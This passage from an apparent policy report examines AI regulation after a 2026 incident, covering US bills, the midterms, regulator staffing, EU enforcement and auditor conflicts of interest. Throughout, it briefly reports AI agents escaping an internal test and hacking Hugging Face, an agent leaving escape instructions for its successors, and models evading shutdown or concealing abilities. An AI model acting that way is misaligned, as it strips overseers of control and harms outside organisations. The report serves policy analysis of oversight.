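| JadePuffer ransomware, reported July 2026 | Apparently none during the attack | Extortion | A security firm | Very little |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | None | Breach of one company | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Bills, letters and inquiries |

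The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack drew attention because it made a good story and because the AI companies stressed its importance. That would explain why the Mexican breaches, which lesser-known security firms described, had so little effect. But Anthropic had also publicised the Chinese espionage, and policymakers in Washington still lost interest within a month.

Another explanation is that no human was in control. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company tests models for AI developers, stressed this in Kahn and Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Yet JadePuffer seems to have run without human control too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University thought the attack mattered because it came soon after Mythos had alarmed officials, so they saw a trend in what they might earlier have treated as a one-off.

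Blame may be as important as any of these. People could blame Chinese spies or criminals for the espionage and the Mexican breaches, and the Mythos escape had no outside victim. Of the five incidents, only the Hugging Face attack had both an innocent victim and an AI developer at fault. It also happened less than four months before an election. Five incidents are too few to separate these explanations. But if blame is what matters, a much more harmful attack by criminals using AI might change the law on developers less than another laboratory accident would.

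### What the attack set off

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The attack alone does not explain them. The FRONTIER Act came from a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published on 4 June, as Roll Call reported, more than a month before the agents escaped. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, cited the attack, but also the White House's earlier restrictions on new models. His Republican partner, Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a bill on incident reporting in June.

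The attack may have changed some details of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident and the July version gave them 72 hours. But the printed bill is time-stamped 22 July, which left only about a day after OpenAI's disclosure to rewrite it. The attack more clearly affected how members argued for the bill, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

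Investigations followed within weeks. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. The same day 15 Republican state attorneys general called the attack "unprecedented and alarming" and told OpenAI to preserve its records. They cited reports of warning signs inside the company, including an agent that had left instructions on how to escape for later versions of itself. In September Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions for a Senate inquiry.

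The attack prompted only some of that autumn's proposals. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes talks on a safety bill between the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune. People who knew of the talks told Semafor that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. A respected insider's warning can apparently lead senators to negotiate even when no one has been harmed, though these talks produced no law before the election.

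By mid-September California's governor had signed two new AI bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, before the attack, so the attack can at most have helped to pass them.

An accident can put a problem on the agenda without settling which law should follow, and people also disagreed about what this attack had shown. Leading American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the intrusion, because requests to study an attack look much like requests to prepare one, so the company used a Chinese open model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford University, by contrast, expected governments to restrict open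 models.

Some security experts had said before the attack that regulation would need a "Three Mile Island for AI". The 1979 accident at that American nuclear plant melted part of a reactor core, but studies have not clearly detected any deaths from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still tightened its rules on operator training, equipment and inspection, largely under powers it already had. No American agency has comparable powers over AI developers, so Congress would have to pass a law before an AI accident without casualties could lead to similar federal rules.

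### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, puts developers into three tiers and adds duties at each. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the thresholds, which for the upper two tiers cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
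| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for an annual audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess safety continuously |

Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, so one that lasted a month could cost $30 million. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million.

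The bill's annual audit would check whether a large developer has followed its own framework, much as Illinois's audits will. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation would also judge whether the precautions are good enough, and could see unedited documents at any time. A new under secretary of commerce would license these organisations and could revoke a licence, for example if models the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. But the developer would choose and hire its own verifier, so a strict one might lose business to a lenient one. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and an annual study of the verifiers' independence.

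The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion and fail if they were $5 billion. In aviation, the limit on fatal failures is the same however useful the aircraft is. The FDA also weighs benefits against harms, but mostly for the same patients, whereas an AI disaster could kill people who had gained nothing from the model.

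The bill would require companies to report more kinds of incident than state law does. Losing control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights would count even if nobody was harmed. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the term and a company could dispute it. If the 72-hour deadline ran from the discovery of the escape, OpenAI's report would have been due on 21 or 22 July, about when the company disclosed the incident anyway. The bill would therefore have changed the timing little in this case, but it would also have applied to a company that preferred to say nothing.

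The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

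Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June, when the government suspended Claude Fable 5. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might still cite a different reason, such as espionage, and use export controls again.

But the secretary could act only if the risk involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Agents that kept breaking into companies but caused far less harm might not meet the test. The bill would give officials some power to order a stop and a limited form of inspection through private verifiers, but no power to refuse a model before release.

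The new under secretary could raise the compute and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

### State laws and Trahan's rewrite

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers, though they could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. The clause appears to cover existing laws too, despite the word "new", since the summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets.

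That could leave a period with few state or federal rules, because the federal framework and audit duties would begin no sooner than a year after the bill became law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until federal replacements were ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project had complained that the broader June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

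Trahan's outline of 19 November addresses that complaint. It proposes floor preemption, under which federal law would override state laws unless they are stricter. The federal deadline for reporting incidents would be 72 hours, so a state could require reports within 24 hours but could not keep a 15-day deadline. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

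Trahan has not released the full text, and Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". It is not obvious whether a state law that sets a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents would qualify. A court might reach different results depending on whether it compared the state and federal laws as a whole or clause by clause.

### Bills that would go further

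The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would generally cover companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue and models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

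Its triggers are lower than the FRONTIER Act's. Officials could act after 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, or if a model evaded shutdown, concealed its abilities or escaped control. The Hugging Face attack could therefore have justified an order. A kill switch would not affect copies of an open model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, is the most drastic of the three. Crowell & Moring says the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. The ban would cover existing models if any one of these were enough, since OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without permission, but it might cover nothing yet if a system had to meet every criterion.

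### Votes in Congress

None of the three bills had become law by early December. The House Science Committee approved 11 other bills from the June package in July, mostly on subjects such as research funding and training. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of these had reached the House floor by mid-September. That week 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces could form a single bill for a vote in December. On 1 December Trahan was still rewriting the act, and Obernolte had not signed on.

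The House did vote that day on a bill that matters to AI companies, passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 to 176. The bill speeds up permits for projects on federal land, including data centres. The Senate had passed it by 62 to 33 on 20 November. Opponents said it would weaken environmental laws and tribal sovereignty, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). Less than a month after an election in which voters had turned against data centres, Congress sent the president a bill that could help companies build more of them.

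### The midterm elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Several winners had made AI part of their campaigns. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator, won a House seat and wants independently verified safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, supports a ban on superintelligence and an independent safety agency.

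It is harder to say whether AI decided many votes. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called AI "crucial" to their choice for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI ranked last on a list of what drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

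The two results can both be right, because a voter may consider five issues major even if one mattered most to their vote. NBC's figure suggests that AI mattered to many people, and Cygnal's suggests that it was rarely their main concern. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin similarly found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

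The NBC question is also limited because someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of rogue AI could have given the same answer. Crowell & Moring and other accounts describe it as asking about AI and data centres together, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres.

### Data centres and frontier models

Local votes show much more clearly what people think of data centres. By one count, the side that wanted to restrict them won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in ten states, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. In the NBC poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports large majorities against local construction.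 That may not be independent confirmation, because the main networks shared one voter survey in 2025 (CBS News, 2025) and may have done so again.

Most of the complaints about data centres concern noise, water, land and higher electricity bills, rather than what AI models can do. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) connects the opposition mainly to the cost of living, but also to wider fears that AI will take jobs and leave people with less control. A data centre may be the only part of the AI industry that residents can see and vote on. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the voters he heard "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" but felt that the world was slipping out of their control.

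Politicians can therefore satisfy much of this anger without regulating frontier models. The new governor of Texas has promised to stop the construction of data centres, but doing so would not require OpenAI to test anything, and the company could build in another state. A national limit on data centres would slow the training of new models by careful and careless developers alike.

The best evidence of public opinion on regulation itself comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey with a separate question about it. In February and March, the centre asked 1,330 people whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, too much or about the right amount. Sixty-five percent answered too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats answered too little, as did 72 percent of independents and 53 percent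 of Republicans.

A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points, or about 4 points for the 519 Republicans alone. Most Americans clearly wanted more regulation, but it is less certain that most Republicans did. The question covered every kind of AI rule, including those on deepfakes and hiring, so the results don't show how many people would support a licence for frontier models. When asked who should lead, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent weren't sure.

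These interviews took place months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain the result. A majority already favoured more regulation, and Congress had not acted on it. Opposition to data centres changed most visibly during the year, rising from 49 percent to 61 percent by the summer, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

### The votes a federal law would need

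From January, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they need 60 votes to end debate, and if Trump vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override. The table assumes that every member votes, every Democrat votes yes, and Democrats win none of the three House seats missing from the totals above.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
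|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Reaching 60 votes in the Senate would take only four Republicans, or 9 percent of the party's senators, and some are already interested in AI legislation. Hawley has sponsored a bill with a Democrat to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, and Cruz and Thune joined the September talks. Overriding a veto would require a quarter of Senate Republicans and 18 percent of House Republicans to vote against a president of their own party. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but they would still need those Republicans to override a veto.

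A federal AI law before January 2029 therefore depends mainly on Trump. He wouldn't have to actively support it, because a bill normally becomes law if he neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days while Congress is in session. Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill he wants, such as the annual defence bill, so that he would have to accept or reject both together.

Floor preemption makes the bargain harder to reach because it removes the main reason companies and many Republicans want a federal law. It gains Trahan few votes beyond those Democrats already have, and the bill still needs Republican votes.

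Democratic committee chairs can investigate without Republican votes or Trump's approval. They can subpoena records of incidents that no law requires a company to report, and question executives under oath. Some House Democrats want a select committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled it out, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI caucus that plans to assess the causes of incidents as they happen.

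### Expectations for 2027

Keith reports that three speakers who disagree about preemption all doubted, at a conference in Washington on 1 December, that a comprehensive federal AI law would come soon. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive any law would be.

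The Hugging Face attack is still recent by the standard of other industries. Congress passed the 1938 drug law about nine months after the elixir poisonings, and nine months after the attack would be April 2027. But the elixir had killed more than 70 people, and the Senate had already passed a drug bill. If Congress passes nothing by the end of 2027, that would probably mean that a frightening accident without victims isn't enough to produce a law, and the effect of a deadly one would still be unknown.

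States may act first. Democrats have gained full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, and lawmakers are considering whether to add compulsory audits.

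## Whether rules on paper become oversight in practice

Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, but inspectors had no agreed way to test a boiler, and passengers kept dying. Laws on frontier AI could also fall short for other reasons. The agency in charge may have too few people, legislators may weaken the law before it takes effect, officials may be slow to use it, or they may depend on the companies they are supposed to oversee.

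### Staff and money

The agencies that oversee medicines, aircraft and reactors are much larger than those that deal with frontier AI.

| Agency | Staff | Budget | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Roughly 16,000 | $6.9 billion a year | Yes |
| FAA, aviation safety branch | About 7,500 | About $1.8 billion a year | Yes |
| NRC | 2,802 | $971 million a year | Yes |
| EU AI Office | 145 | €46.5 million at the start | Yes, through the Commission |
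| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £100 million at the start | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A few dozen | About $10 million a year | No |

The law firm Faegre Drinker gives the FDA's budget for fiscal year 2026. The FDA had nearly 20,000 employees before the government announced about 3,500 job cuts in 2025. The FAA employs about 45,000 people, most of them in air traffic control. The NRC has requested 2,606 full-time posts and $892.3 million for fiscal year 2027, 196 fewer posts and $79.1 million less than the year before. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the AI Office's staff numbers, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the European and British starting budgets.

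These totals exaggerate the difference, because the older agencies have far more to do. The FDA's food programme alone has requested 4,049 posts, according to Food Safety Magazine. The NRC has about 30 employees for each of the country's 90 or so reactors, but its staff also oversee nuclear fuel, waste, and radioactive materials in hospitals and factories. An AI regulator would have a handful of frontier developers to oversee.

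A better yardstick is the 90 to 120 people needed to give each of six developers a supervisory team as big as a large bank's. The AI Office has 72 people in the relevant teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which would bring the total to 110 if the EU's 2027 budget funds them all. The office is short of staff, but a few dozen appointments could fix that.

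The 72 also have other work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the EU's recent amendments put the AI Office in charge of many AI products as well as models. It cites a recommendation from the advocacy group Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another advocacy group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few most capable developers.

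Headcounts also don't measure skill. Britain set up its institute outside much of the normal civil service bureaucracy, and at least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025, Transformer reports. Britain therefore has experienced testers who can't block a model, while the EU has the legal power but fewer people who know how to use it. The American centre lacks that power and has little money. Funding may be the easiest of these problems to solve, since the FDA and NRC already charge the companies they regulate. A fee of 0.1 percent on a developer with $40 billion in revenue would raise $40 million, about four times the centre's budget.

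An agency with enough power but too few skilled people can fail to see a disaster coming. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the US Minerals Management Service had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency could order a company to stop drilling, but many of its inspectors felt poorly trained, and one told a government review that he relied on company staff to explain the equipment.

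### Laws weakened before they take effect

Colorado passed one of the broadest American AI laws in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers and the companies using such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most of those companies to assess a system's effects every year. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it weeks before it was due to take effect.

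The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software has played a part in an important decision, explain an unfavourable result, and offer a way to correct errors and ask for a human review. These duties begin in January 2027, and nobody had to comply with the stricter version. The case concerns uses of AI rather than frontier models, and California's law on frontier developers took effect on time. But the case still shows the risk of a long delay between passing a law and applying it, because opponents can keep lobbying before the public has received any benefit to defend.

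The EU has also postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article reporting that fears about Europe's competitiveness had already slowed the law's implementation. The EU also delayed the rules because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready.

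The postponement did not cover general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over their developers in August 2026, as planned. So the EU has delayed much of its use-based regulation but left its rules on frontier developers intact. From 2 December 2026, the same amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

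Banking shows that a weaker law may do no visible harm for years. Until 2018, a bank with $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest federal rules. Congress then raised the threshold to $250 billion. Regulators could still have applied many of those rules to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 they relaxed the rules instead. Silicon Valley Bank grew to about $210 billion without facing the full set, and failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also blamed the looser rules and the less assertive supervision that came with them.

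### What the Commission has done since August 2026

By early December 2026 the European Commission had announced no fine and no formal proceeding under its new powers over general-purpose models. It had used only the mildest of them, the power to ask for information:

- In late August it sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.
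- In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations.
- On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

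The requests have already exposed a weakness in the reporting duty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so officials would have to check their monitoring as well as their reports. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that asks for the capacity to do this.

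The law may not cover the incidents at all. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around the exemption by treating the escape as a failure to assess risk properly. If that argument fails, European officials will have little more control over internal testing than American officials do.

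Four months without a formal case is not especially slow. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first proceeding, against X, that December. Christoph says such early cases made companies take the law more seriously even before any fines. But the Commission did not fine X until December 2025, two years after opening the case, when it imposed €120 million. If a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 and took as long, it would end around the end of 2028, and by then the company would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

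If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can close the matter faster by making them legally binding. It prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". Informal talks can fix problems quickly, but the public may never learn what officials asked for or whether they got it.

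Politics could slow a decision further. When the European Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. But Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has criticised the Commission, saying that enforcement of the AI Act is not at the level he would like.

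Bank supervision shows that even officials with constant access may find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had told the bank that its risk management was poor. The Federal Reserve had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, but the bank collapsed before officials delivered it.

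### Auditors chosen by the company

Governments that lack experts often let companies do part of the checking. The FAA has relied on private engineers for decades, because it could never employ enough people to examine every part of every aircraft. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has had authority to approve many documents and tests on the agency's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

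The FAA at first kept control of some of the certification work on the 737 MAX, but handed more of it to a Boeing unit as the process went on. The unit's members acted for the government, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the members who responded said they felt undue pressure. During certification, Boeing also changed MCAS, the automatic system involved in both crashes, and key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. The original version could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees.

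Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing appoints to the unit and assign its own safety advisers to them, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about systems that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. Congress kept delegation because the FAA would need thousands more engineers to replace it.

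Plans for auditing frontier AI avoid one of these problems, since Illinois's audits, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act all rely on outside organisations. But the developer would choose and pay its auditor, and there are so few developers that offending one and losing its business could ruin an auditor. European rules have a similar weakness. Virkkunen says that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test those models, and the August requests asked developers how they had done so.

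Accounting has struggled with the same conflict for longer. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting, so a strict audit could have cost it more than the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced every five years, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a board committee, and created a public body to inspect auditors.

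An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. The state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 plants. For a random group of these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

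A regulator could copy most of this for frontier AI. Developers would pay into a fund, officials would assign the auditor, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. The repeat tests would be the hardest part to copy. Two people can measure the concentration of chimney smoke in the same way, but two teams testing a frontier model may get different results because one wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. A difference in results therefore wouldn't clearly show that either team had been lenient.

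### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Capture seldom requires bribery. Officials may hope for a job at a company they regulate, depend on its staff to explain the technology, or spend so much time with its engineers that they come to see problems as the company does.

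An honest but understaffed agency can miss the same faults as a captured one, so weak oversight doesn't prove capture. A decision that favours a company against the advice of the agency's own experts would be stronger evidence. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX reported several cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical staff after Boeing objected. One concerned how to protect the rudder cables from debris if an engine broke apart. The offshore drilling agency had a different conflict of interest, because it both collected oil revenue for the government and policed safety. After the 2010 disaster the government gave those jobs to separate agencies, as Congress had done with the promotion and regulation of nuclear power.

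Other safeguards limit how close individual officials get to a company. The NRC normally moves a resident inspector to another plant after at most seven years. A senior bank examiner may not work for a bank within a year of leading its supervision. Whistleblower channels, such as the one the AI Office has opened, give officials a source of information that managers don't control. But rotation removes inspectors who have learned how a plant works, and a long ban on industry jobs could put off the people an AI agency most needs, many of whom now work for developers.

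Paying for regulation with industry fees creates another kind of dependence. Fees covered nearly 51 percent of the FDA's enacted 2026 budget, a record share according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The arrangement is safer than a company hiring its own auditor, because the law sets the fees and a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient agency. But the industry negotiates the terms of the fee programme with the FDA every five years, including target times for decisions. An AI agency with similar funding would have more money to hire experts, but developers could regularly press for faster reviews.

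Government testers who work by agreement with developers depend on them even more. If the British institute published a harsh report on a model, the developer could refuse to give it access to the next one. There is no public evidence that this risk has softened the institute's findings, but a legal right of access would remove the incentive to soften them.

### Nuclear and bank rules since 2025

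The regulatory gap could also narrow if governments relax the older regimes. American regulators of reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks can all still refuse approval and order a halt, but some have begun to use these powers more lightly.

The largest changes have been in nuclear power. In his order of 23 May 2025, Trump set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and told the NRC to rewrite its regulations completely, with final rules due by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk, and called for a smaller NRC workforce. The following month he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, although the commission is supposed to be independent of the president.

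The faster reviews began before the new rules. In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower a permit to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming, about two years after it applied. Vogtle's owners had waited nearly four years for their licence. This comparison overstates the improvement, because Vogtle's licence covered both construction and operation, whereas TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate its reactor. The faster reviews are also partly due to the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 2024 to make licensing more efficient.

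The NRC is shrinking as companies plan more reactors. Its 2027 budget request has 18.2 percent fewer posts than in 2018 and would cut funding for its reactor safety programme by 8.3 percent in one year. The NRC's explanation, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*, includes expected efficiencies in oversight and licensing and a reduction in reactor research. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, some senators doubted that a smaller NRC could keep its standards, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a small increase in risk would take years to show up in the accident record.

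Bank supervisors have changed course as well. In autumn 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on a bank's procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut the supervision staff at its Washington headquarters from nearly 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026, although most examiners work for its regional banks. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting the problems for which their examiners could formally criticise a bank.

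Supporters of these changes also cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. They argue that examiners wrote up dozens of procedural faults but didn't press hard enough on the main danger, which was that rising interest rates had wiped out much of the value of the bank's bonds. Fewer, better-aimed criticisms might have worked. But poor procedures are often the only warning before losses appear, so examiners who must first show a material financial risk may have to wait until the money is already in danger.

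The trend isn't uniform. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX aircraft, a task the agency had taken away in 2019, but the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks. Faegre Drinker reports that Congress rejected the administration's deeper cuts to the FDA's 2026 budget, and the request for 2027 would raise it by 3.3 percent to $7.2 billion. Industry fees would supply $3.9 billion of that, more than half (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA budget proposal*).
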